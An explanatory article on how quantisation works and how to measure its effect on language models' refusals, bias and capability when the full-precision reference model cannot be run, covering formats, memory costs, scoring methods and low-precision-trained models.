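# Evaluating the safety of quantised models when the higher-precision reference cannot be run

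## Quantisation and how its effect on safety is measured

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and the computer multiplies them with the input to produce each next piece of text. Developers usually publish the weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 and sometimes as few as 2, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Most people who quantise a model use post-training quantisation, which converts a finished model without further training. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates low precision during training so that the finished weights work well at that precision.

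Quantisation discards information, and the people who design the methods have mostly measured how this affects usefulness. Whether a quantised model still declines harmful requests is a separate question that matters in practice. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* points out that a developer may evaluate a model at full precision and ship a build compressed several times over, so a certificate that omits the precision may describe a model that no user has. Testing both versions and subtracting one score from the other would measure the difference, but only someone who can run both can do this.

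### Rounding weights to a grid

The basic operation is rounding. Take a small block of weights, find the largest in absolute size, and divide the range it spans into equal steps. Each weight then becomes the whole number of steps nearest to it, and the computer stores that whole number plus one shared step size (the scale) for the block. At *b* bits a symmetric grid runs from −(2^(b−1) − 1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, which means −127 to 127 at 8 bits and −7 to 7 at 4 bits. In symbols:

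step = max|w| ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1), code = round(w ÷ step), restored weight = code × step

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes this scheme, "absmax", as the most common one. For a block holding 0.42, −0.17, 0.06 and −0.70, the largest absolute value is 0.70, so the step is 0.70 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10 at 4 bits.

| Weight | 8-bit code | Restored | Error | 4-bit code | Restored | Error |
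|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 76 | 0.4189 | 0.0011 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −0.17 | −31 | −0.1709 | 0.0009 | −2 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | 11 | 0.0606 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| −0.70 | −127 | −0.7000 | 0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |

The average error is about 0.00065 at 8 bits and 0.0225 at 4 bits, which is about 35 times larger. The step is only 18 times wider, and the rest of the increase comes from where these particular weights happen to fall relative to the quantisation levels. Small weights have the largest relative errors. At 4 bits, for example, the weight of 0.06 becomes 0.10, which is two-thirds too large.

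The largest weight sets the step for the whole block, so one extreme value makes the other weights less accurate. Changing −0.70 to −7.0 raises the 4-bit step to 1.0, and the other three weights all round to zero. At 8 bits they stay nonzero, but 0.42 comes back as 0.44, an error as large as the 4-bit error before the change. Methods therefore give each small block its own scale, which, as Dettmers and colleagues explain, confines an outlier's effect to its own block.

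A grid need not be symmetric. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, give the version that stretches the grid from the smallest weight in the group to the largest:

code = round((w − min) ÷ (max − min) × (2^b − 1))

On the original block, this places 16 levels between −0.70 and 0.42, a step of about 0.075, and reduces the average 4-bit error from 0.0225 to about 0.005. Two models labelled "4-bit" can therefore differ considerably in how far quantisation has moved their weights.

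The scales also take up storage. In Q8_0, one of the formats described below, each group of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 8.5 bits.

Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads a text. Activations are harder to round because a few dimensions hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest. *LLM.int8()* kept those dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and multiplied everything else in 8 bits. This roughly halved the memory of models with up to 175 billion parameters "without any performance degradation", where performance meant the prediction of ordinary text and accuracy on standard tasks.

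### The formats and what they try to preserve

FP32 stores a number in 32 bits as a floating-point value, with a significand and an exponent. FP16 and BF16 do the same in 16 bits, but BF16 gives up some precision for a wider range, which the *GGUF quantization guide* notes helps in training. For most current models, the unquantised "full precision" original uses one of these two 16-bit formats. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. INT8 and INT4 are integer grids like those in the examples above.

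GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers. Its levels have names such as Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The digit is the nominal number of bits, the K marks a family of methods with a more elaborate block structure, and the final S or M (small or medium) indicates how many extra bits the more sensitive parts of the model receive. Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation explains that llama.cpp rounds only the weights and converts them back to higher precision for computation. It also explains that one file can hold different parts of a model at different levels. The digit in the name is therefore only approximate: for Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 3.16 for Q2_K. A set of versions of one model at successively fewer bits is called a precision ladder.

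AWQ and GPTQ are two other common methods for quantising models to 4 bits, mostly for models that run on graphics cards. Both use calibration data, a sample of text that the user runs through the original model before converting it.

- GPTQ works through a layer's weights in order. After rounding some, it adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on the calibration text stays close to what it was. The quantity it minimises is the reconstruction error.
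- AWQ looks at which channels of a layer carry large activations on the calibration text and rescales the weights so that those channels lose less in the rounding.

The choice of calibration text can affect a quantised model's accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues found random tokens good enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but at 4 bits random tokens reduced accuracy, so they switched to a text dataset. Plain rounding to FP8 needed no calibration data.

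None of these objectives includes safety. GPTQ is designed to reproduce layer outputs and AWQ to protect influential channels, both using text supplied by the user, which does not normally include harmful requests and refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), from a research project that tests quantised models on consumer hardware, compares GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ and finds that none of them uses safety-aware calibration. The usual checks after quantisation do not measure safety either. The llama.cpp documentation lists perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the quantised model's output probabilities have drifted from the original's.

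Quantisation can be done in a way that takes safety into account. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) score each weight by estimating how sensitive the model's behaviour on safety and fairness data is to it, then subtracting a multiple of the same measure on general text. They keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. But someone who downloads a ready-made 4-bit model should assume that its maker did not take such steps.

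### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Qwen2.5-7B, which appears often in this literature, has 7.62 billion parameters. At 16 bits it needs 7.62 × 2 ≈ 15.2 GB, and at Q8_0 it needs 7.62 × 8.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 8.1 GB. A graphics card with 12 GB of memory can hold the 8-bit version, with a few gigabytes to spare for the running conversation, but not the 16-bit one. Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026) reports a real conversion that shrank Llama 3.1 8B by about the same proportion, from 14.96 GB to 8.0 GB.

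The table repeats the calculation for the other formats and for a model of one trillion parameters. The GGUF figures use the bits per weight that llama.cpp lists for Llama 3.1 8B. Figures for other models differ slightly because the mixture of precisions varies.

| Format | Bits per weight | 7.62 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 30.5 GB | 4,000 GB |
| FP16, BF16 | 16 | 15.2 GB | 2,000 GB |
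| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.1 GB | 1,063 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 7.6 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.3 GB | 820 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.4 GB | 713 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.7 GB | 612 GB |
| AWQ, GPTQ (4-bit) | about 4 | 3.8 GB | 500 GB |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.5 GB | 455 GB |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 3.0 GB | 395 GB |

The same problem arises at a trillion parameters, but on much more expensive equipment. A server with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB of memory, just enough to hold the weights at Q4_K_M. Holding them at 16 bits would take more than three such servers. An evaluator with one server can therefore test the 4-bit version but nothing above Q4_K_M in the table. Well-equipped groups also have this problem. Kurtić and colleagues had to spread the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over several machines to get its 16-bit scores, and they left out one long-text test at that size because it was too computationally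 demanding for their cluster.

### Scoring safety

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The requests often come from AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful instructions. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and researchers often use it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal.

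Refusal and harmful compliance rates do not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse without giving any harmful help. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used human labels to estimate both rates for eight small models at 16 bits. The models refused 63.6% of the AdvBench instructions and complied harmfully with 28.0%, leaving roughly 8% that were neither. Quantisation can increase that remainder. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), linguists labelled the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points, from 90.6% at 16 bits to 78.8% under QUIP#, a 2-bit method. Unsafe answers rose by 6.1 points, and errors such as gibberish and repeated text rose by 5.6. Treating the whole fall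 in safe answers as harm would therefore roughly double the apparent increase in harm.

A high refusal rate is also not good in itself, since a model that declines everything scores 100%. Careful evaluators therefore add harmless requests that sound dangerous and measure over-refusal, the share of these that the model declines. Abbas and colleagues measured over-refusal at 18.6% for their eight models before quantisation.

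An evaluator can identify refusals with a string-matching classifier, which looks for set phrases such as "I cannot help with". The version that Abbas and colleagues started from searches the first 200 characters of each reply for any of 30 phrases. Another option is a judge, a second language model that labels each reply. Judges take more compute and also mislabel some replies, though the one that Kharinaev and colleagues used agreed with human raters 92% of the time. Judges and string matching disagree widely on replies from some models.

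Many audits also test truthfulness and bias. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each BBQ item pairs a description of a situation involving people from different social groups with a question about them. In the ambiguous items, the text does not settle the answer, so a model that names someone instead of answering "unknown" may be relying on a stereotype. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, so the ideal score is 50.

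Multiple-choice safety tests measure whether a model can pick out the safe answer from a list. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the same as the original model. On open-ended requests, 63.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. Open-ended tests are therefore the ones to rely on for finding out whether a quantised model will help with something harmful.

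### Subtracting the reference

None of these scores shows by itself what quantisation did. A refusal rate of 60% could be a sharp fall or no change at all. Red Hat makes the general point about compression, that without a baseline there is no way to measure what it changed. Kurtić and colleagues make it as a criticism of an earlier study, which tested quantised models of up to 405 billion parameters without reporting full-precision scores and so left the effect of quantisation "unclear". The model whose scores serve as the baseline is the reference, and the change is

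change = score of the quantised model − score of the reference

with the same prompts and the same settings for both. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) supplies an extreme case. Llama 3.2 1B refused 93.6% of harmful requests at FP16 and 25.5% after GPTQ, a change of −68.2 percentage points. The percentages fit 206 and 56 refusals out of 220, the combined size of the AdvBench and jailbreak sets that Banterhearts used, so the conversion cost the model 150 refusals.

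Results from different audits are easy to misread because researchers calculate the change in safety differently. Kharinaev and colleagues subtract the quantised score from the reference score, so a loss of safety is positive. Others divide the loss by the reference score and report a relative loss. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B goes from refusing 37.3% of harmful medical requests to 30.7% at 4 bits, and Meditron-7B, a medical model, goes from 10.2% to 7.3%. Qwen lost more in percentage points (6.6 against 2.9), but Meditron lost more in relative terms (28% against 18%). Percentage points are the safer default here, since they translate directly into the number of additional harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

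Subtracting one score from another is misleading when the ideal score is in the middle of the scale. Al Hakim and colleagues instead compare each score's distance from the ideal of 50. In their tests, Gemma 7B scored 60.9 on the English CrowS-Pairs at full precision and 43.6 under SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method. Subtraction gives −17.3, which looks like a huge improvement or deterioration depending on which direction the reader assumes is better. The distance from 50 fell from 10.9 to 6.4, a modest improvement.

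An evaluator who cannot run the higher-precision reference also cannot estimate the change in safety from experience, because the effect of quantisation varies too much. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites six audits of quantised chat models and notes that the effects differ in sign between models and methods. Kharinaev and colleagues found that even the ranking of methods differed between models. At 4 bits, QUIK left Llama 3.1 8B as safe as before but lowered Mistral 7B's safety score by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points and Mistral's by only 1.7.

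The result then depends on having the right reference, but evaluators often use whichever one is available. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) analyses the same 51 combinations of model and format as the Banterhearts reports, and measures each change from FP16 or, where that was unavailable, from the highest precision that was available. The reference is FP16 for four of the six models and Q8_0 for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Banterhearts explains that Ollama, the program it used to run the models, offered no FP16 variant of these two, and neither would have fitted on the project's 12 GB card at 16 bits anyway. So when the paper lists changes of −13.6 points for Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S and −12.3 for Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K, the first is measured from FP16 and the second from Q8_0. The difference in safety between Qwen's Q8_0 and FP16 versions was not measured. Such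 gaps become more common with larger models, and a model made in low precision from the start may have no higher-precision version to run.

If a quantised model matches its higher-precision reference in capability, but nobody can run the reference, does the evaluator have good grounds to infer that the two also match in safety? If not, what should the evaluator subtract in place of the reference's safety score, and how wrong can the result be?

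## When a higher-precision reference is out of reach

An evaluator may lack a higher-precision reference for four reasons. The original may be too big for the evaluator's machines. The developer may have kept it private. The developer may have trained or finished the model in low precision, so that no higher-precision original exists. Or the evaluator may be testing a hosted service without knowing what precision it runs at. The evaluator can solve the first problem by paying for larger machines, but not the third.

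### The original exists but is too big

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 so that they would fit in the available GPU memory. Both are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which divide most of their weights among many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion. The machine normally still has to hold all the weights, because the next token may need any of the experts. The study was not about safety, but a safety evaluator with the same hardware would also be unable to fit the higher-precision versions in memory.

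A server can fall only slightly short of the memory needed to run the reference. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the minimum memory for serving the language model A.X K2 as 646 GB in FP8 and 370 GB in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The 640 GB server from the earlier memory calculation is therefore 6 GB short of what the FP8 version needs. The developers also use FP8 as the baseline when they measure the 4-bit version's accuracy. The average over eleven tasks falls from 78.95 to 78.19, but this doesn't include any change between 16 bits and 8.

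### The developer publishes only quantised files

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The page for its newest model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the tags "compressed-tensors", a file format for quantised weights, and "8-bit precision". These tags do not show whether Moonshot has a finished 16-bit version. They may not even show how many bits each weight uses, because software can pack two 4-bit codes into one 8-bit unit, as in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

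When Moonshot AI released the previous model, Kimi K3, a user complained on the release's discussion page that it made no sense to publish the 4-bit version and keep the 16-bit one "locked away". Others replied that the 4-bit version was the model. The files look the same in either case, so only the developer's account of the training can show which is true.

If a finished 16-bit version exists, the change in safety from quantisation has a true value that the developer could measure, so it makes sense for an evaluator to ask the developer for scores or access. If no such version exists, the developer has no 16-bit scores or model to share.

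### The developer finishes the model in low precision

Developers train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training), then teach it to follow instructions, reason and decline harmful requests (post-training). Several of the largest open-weight models have gone through one or both stages in low precision.

| Model | Low-precision format | Stage at which the developer used it |
|---|---|---|
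| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | Pre-training |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | MXFP4 (experts) | Post-training |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 (experts) | Post-training |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 (experts) | Post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | MXFP4 (experts) | Post-training |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says OpenAI post-trained both open-weight models with their expert weights in MXFP4. In this format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits. The file sizes fit this. For the larger model, 114.71 billion expert weights at 4.25 bits take 60.9 GB, and the remaining 2.12 billion weights would take 4.2 GB at 16 bits. The total is 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB, close to the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI lists. The pre-training precision is less clear. Zhang and colleagues mention a rumour that OpenAI used FP4 but found no public documentation of the training configuration.

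Moonshot applied quantisation-aware training to the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking during post-training. Its announcement on the Kimi website reports every benchmark score at INT4. The *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card describes the savings in memory and response time as "lossless", but outside readers cannot check this from INT4 scores alone because they have no higher-precision scores to compare them with.

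Moonshot moved to MXFP4 for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, quantisation-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Users on another Moonshot AI discussion page quote a passage of the technical report which adds that this training continued through reinforcement learning, and that the attention layers and other non-expert parts stayed in higher precision. So the users who called the 4-bit version "the model" were right about the finished product. The quoted passage covers only post-training, so it doesn't support other users' claim that Moonshot trained K3 entirely in MXFP4.

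*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert weight. At every step it rounds the master copy to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8 and computes with that. It then uses the resulting errors to adjust the 32-bit copy. When the model writes answers during reinforcement learning, it runs on the actual 4-bit weights, so that its behaviour matches what users will get. The successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, keeps 4-bit experts. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists it among models "released with quantized weights", along with gpt-oss-20b and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

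### A hosted service runs an unknown version

Moonshot's model card compares K3 with several closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check the format of K3's weights, but outside evaluators of the closed models see only the answers the service returns. They cannot tell from these whether the model ran at 16 bits or 4, or whether the provider changed the precision between tests.

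Open-weight models can raise the same problem when someone else hosts them. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026), a listing on a hosting service, gives the format as FP8, although Moonshot published the model in MXFP4. Disclosing the format at least lets users know that somebody has converted the weights. If a service doesn't disclose its format, an evaluator can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service, but a difference may have causes other than precision. Moonshot warns, for example, that chatting with K2 Thinking on its website may not reproduce the benchmark scores, because the chat mode has fewer tools and allows fewer tool calls.

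### Why converting the weights to 16 bits does not help

Converting a 4-bit model to a 16-bit file leaves its weights at the same quantised values, so the converted model cannot stand in for the missing reference.

An MXFP4 code has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and the scale that multiplies it is always a power of two. Take a master weight of 0.0245 in a block whose scale is 1/64:

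0.0245 × 64 = 1.568, which rounds to 1.5

1.5 ÷ 64 = 0.0234375

BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits. The number 1.5 needs only two (it is 1.1 in binary), and dividing it by 64 changes only the exponent. BF16 therefore stores 0.0234375 exactly, as it does every other MXFP4 value of ordinary size. But any master weight between about 0.0195 and 0.0273 would have been rounded to this same number. The published file does not record the original weight, so no conversion can recover it.

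Developers rely on such exact conversions. DeepSeek's conversion from FP4 to FP8 is lossless if the scales within each larger FP8 block do not differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. A user re-encoded K3 in a different 4-bit format as *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16*, which takes up 5.45% more space than the original. Every weight the user checked matched the original.

Other formats may not convert exactly to BF16. Zhang and colleagues describe an FP8 layout with 32-bit scales that need not be powers of two. Multiplying a code by such a scale can give more digits than BF16 can hold, so the conversion rounds the weight again, by up to 0.4%. This makes the weights slightly different from the published ones without recovering the developer's original weights. An INT4 format can have the same problem.

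Confusion is most likely when the converted file is labelled with a higher precision than the release it was made from. Red Hat AI's *Kimi-K3-FP8-BLOCK* (2026) is an 8-bit copy of K3 made from Moonshot's 4-bit release. Someone comparing K3 at several precisions might treat this copy as the higher-precision reference, find that it and the 4-bit version refuse the same share of harmful requests, and conclude that 4-bit quantisation did not make K3 less safe. The comparison would only show that converting the published weights to FP8 had no visible effect on the refusal rate.

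### Whether a model without an original can lose safety

"Safety lost to quantisation" normally means that a finished model refused certain requests and its quantised copy does not. That meaning does not fit gpt-oss, because OpenAI taught the models to refuse during post-training, the same stage in which it quantised the expert weights. As far as the model card shows, there was never a finished, unquantised gpt-oss whose refusals quantisation could have damaged.

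One could still look for a reference in the 32-bit master weights, which a developer may have kept. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why it would be strange to run a model on these weights. Training updates the master weights, but the computation only uses their rounded values. With a scale of 1, a 0.02 increase in a master weight, from 1.24 to 1.26, raises the rounded weight by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. The exact position of a master weight between two rounding boundaries thus has no direct effect on the model's answers, and training has not tested whether the model works at those positions. When a master weight causes too many such jumps, Wang and colleagues even reset it to its rounded value. DeepSeek could presumably run V4 on its master weights and compare the scores, but a higher refusal rate there would not mean that users once had a model that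 refused more often.

The model from before quantisation began is no better as a reference. For K3, that is the model before supervised fine-tuning, so any difference in refusals would include the effect of nearly everything Moonshot did to make K3 follow instructions and decline harmful ones.

The remaining candidate is a twin, trained on the same data with the same method but at 16 bits throughout. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for a model with the design of gpt-oss-20b, trained from scratch. The MXFP4 run reached a validation loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) of 3.3350, and the 16-bit run reached 3.3283. The researchers did not teach the models to refuse, but a developer could do so and compare the refusals. The comparison would show how the choice of training precision affects safety, though some of the difference would be due to chance, because two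 training runs differ even at the same precision. The twin would also not be an earlier version of the model that people use.

It therefore seems best not to say that a model lost safety to quantisation if its developer finished it in low precision. The phrase makes sense again once someone compresses that model further. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a copy intended partly for small teams without large GPU budgets, has a valid reference in Moonshot's 4-bit release, which is the highest-precision version of K3.

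### Which questions need a reference

People asking about the safety of a quantised model may want to know any of three things, and the missing reference affects some of these more than others.

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Is the deployed model safe enough? | The deployed model and a standard; no reference |
| Did quantisation make it less safe? | The version that someone quantised, run with the same prompts and settings |
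| Does a safety evaluation of the original carry over? | The exact version that the evaluation covered, or a full record of its results |

Hospitals and regulators usually care about whether the deployed model is safe enough, which depends on its behaviour and the standard the evaluator sets. Evaluators can answer this question in all four cases, including a hosted service of unknown precision, though the answer for a hosted service holds only until the provider changes the model. The effect of quantisation can be almost irrelevant to the answer. Meditron-7B, the medical model from the clinical tests described earlier, refused only about one harmful request in ten even before quantisation. Most people would call that unacceptable, and the further drop of a few points at 4 bits hardly changes the decision.

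Whether quantisation made a model less safe is a causal question, and it matters most to people choosing between formats or designing a new one. The right reference is the model that was quantised, which need not be 16-bit. It is an FP8 model for the 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 in *Reading Between the Dots* and an MXFP4 model for a 2.5-bit K3. A lower-precision version of the reference can stand in for it, as Q8_0 did for two 7B models in the Banterhearts tests, but any difference between the two then goes unmeasured.

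The last question is whether findings about the original model still apply to a quantised copy when the evaluation is too demanding to repeat. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find out how much an attacker could get out of it in biology and cybersecurity, and had its internal safety advisory group review the results. A small team that makes a 2-bit copy is unlikely to do all this again. Tech Policy Press takes the strict view that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. That is a sensible default, but some findings are probably more likely than others to hold after quantisation. OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" threshold in either field, and rounding the weights is unlikely to make a model more capable, so this finding probably still applies. There is less reason to assume that a quantised copy still refuses harmful requests, because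 rounding can reduce refusals.

An evaluator can sometimes check whether an evaluation carries over to a quantised model without running the original. If the developer has published the prompts, settings, scoring method and individual results, the evaluator can run the same test on the quantised copy and compare. The record also has to identify the tested version precisely. "Tested at 4 bits" may not be enough, because Tech Policy Press found that nominal precision labels understated the real compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the builds it examined.

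### What it costs to run the original

"Infeasible" often means that running the original would be expensive or slow. Suppose an evaluator wants a 16-bit reference for a model with a trillion parameters. The weights take 2,000 GB, and four rented servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each provide 2,560 GB, leaving some room for the running conversations. Spreading one model over several machines is fairly routine: the command that Red Hat AI gives for its 8-bit K3 uses 16 GPUs on two machines. The cost is roughly

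cost = GPUs × hourly price × (setup hours + tokens ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3,600)

These figures are assumptions: 32 GPUs at $3 an hour each, three hours to download and load the model, and 2,000 test prompts. Reply length and speed vary a great deal in practice, so the table gives a low and a high value for each. The speed is the total for all the prompts the servers process at once.

| Tokens per reply | Tokens per second | Hours | Cost |
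|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 3.6 | $340 |
| 500 | 50 | 8.6 | $820 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 14.1 | $1,350 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 114.1 | $10,950 |

The longer replies are for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Even at twice the rental price, a single run with short replies would cost less than $2,000. Staff time and failed attempts could easily add more than that, and a study of twenty such models would be expensive, but many research groups could afford to study one.

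An evaluator who can't afford enough GPU memory can keep the weights in main memory, which is much cheaper but much slower. The server in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) has 1 TiB (about 1,100 GB) of main memory. That is enough for DeepSeek-V3, which takes about 671 GB in FP8, the format in which DeepSeek trained it. The processor has to read the 37 billion weights in use, or 37 GB, for each token. The server's memory can deliver at most about 375 GB per second if all sixteen of its channels are working. If the software achieves a third of that, it would produce about three tokens per second, and 2,000 replies of 500 tokens would take nearly four days. With a string-matching classifier that reads only the first 200 characters, the evaluator could stop each reply after about 50 tokens and finish in nine or ten hours, but a judge would need the whole reply.

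The same approach works for smaller models. The two 7B models that were too big for Banterhearts' graphics card at 16 bits would each fit in the main memory of a desktop computer with 32 GB.

A model can also run on hardware that lacks support for its format. The AMD accelerators in that server cannot compute in FP4 directly, so the people running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on them had the software unpack the 4-bit weights as the model ran, which slowed it down.

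Training a 16-bit counterpart to a low-precision model could cost millions of dollars. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Renting enough machines to hold K3 in BF16 would be far cheaper, but it would waste money because all 5,600 GB of weights would be converted from the 4-bit release.

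## What it means for two versions to match in capability

People who call a 4-bit model "as good as the original" may mean that it gets the same benchmark score, answers the same questions correctly, or gives nearly the same probability to every next token. These forms of capability match differ greatly in strength, and only the last comes close to guaranteeing anything about safety.

### Equal totals within a margin

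In the weakest sense, a quantised model matches the original if its total benchmark score falls within some margin of the original's. Kurtić and colleagues report this comparison as recovery, the quantised score as a percentage of the 16-bit score. On one set of standard tasks, 4-bit versions of the Llama 3.1 models recovered 99.36% on average. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 98.7% on those tasks but only 96.1% on a harder set. With a margin of 2%, it matches the original on the first set but not on the second.

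A margin also has to be wide enough for the test to detect a difference of that size. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.41 ± 1.15 at Q4_K_M and 79.08 ± 1.12 at Q5_0 (± one standard error) on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.15² + 1.12²) ≈ 1.6 points, so the gap of 1.67 could easily be chance. The scoring rule can change the scores by far more than that gap. These scores come from a lenient rule that looks for the answer anywhere in the reply, and under a strict rule about format the same two versions scored 14.48 and 37.68.

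Two versions that match on the tasks tested may still differ on others. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found average losses of less than one point at 8 bits. But in BNB-nf4, a common 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long texts in many languages. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, lost very little in the same format.

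### The same outcome on every item

Two versions can have the same total and still disagree on many questions. Suppose both answer 1,000 questions:

| | Quantised right | Quantised wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both score 70%, but 120 items (12%) flipped. Equal totals would even allow 600 flips, if the quantised model got all 300 of the original's wrong answers right and 300 of its right answers wrong. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation as

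quantised score = original score + flips × (2f − 1) ÷ N

where *f* is the share of flips that are improvements and *N* is the number of items. With *f* = 0.5 the score stays the same however many items flip. With *f* = 0.45, the 120 flips above would be 54 improvements and 66 losses, and the score would fall by only 1.2 points.

Two versions of a model can have the same refusal rate while refusing different requests. If the quantised model helps with 60 harmful requests that the higher-precision version refused, and refuses 60 that the higher-precision version helped with, the refusal rate doesn't change. Whether the model's safety has changed depends on what the two groups of requests were about.

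*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models, which are now old, under six quantisation schemes. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit models, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 3–6% of answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 8–16% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These figures exclude questions that both versions answered wrongly but differently. Counting those questions would add 20–40% to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

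Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it corrects a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to prefer their right answers by a wide margin and their wrong ones by a narrow margin, so small errors in the weights change a larger share of the wrong ones. Under one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Assuming a starting accuracy of 60%, the model would have lost 3.0 percentage points, and the changed wrong answers would have made up 5.3% of all questions. If between a third and a half of those became correct, it would have regained 1.8 to 2.6 points.

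Newer models show the same pattern with fewer flips. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,838 questions of PIQA. Its accuracy was 77.3% at 16 bits and 77.2% in Q4_0, an older 4-bit format. That is a difference of about two questions, but about 75 answers had flipped. An item-by-item match is evidence of equal capability only if the model's answers depend on the questions. In the same paper, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2B answered "true" to every question in a reading test, at every precision down to 2 bits, and so scored 62.2% each time with no flips.

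Flip rates can be high on bias tests too. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that 13–14% of answers to BBQ and one other test flipped even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers flipped most, as with flips between right and wrong answers.

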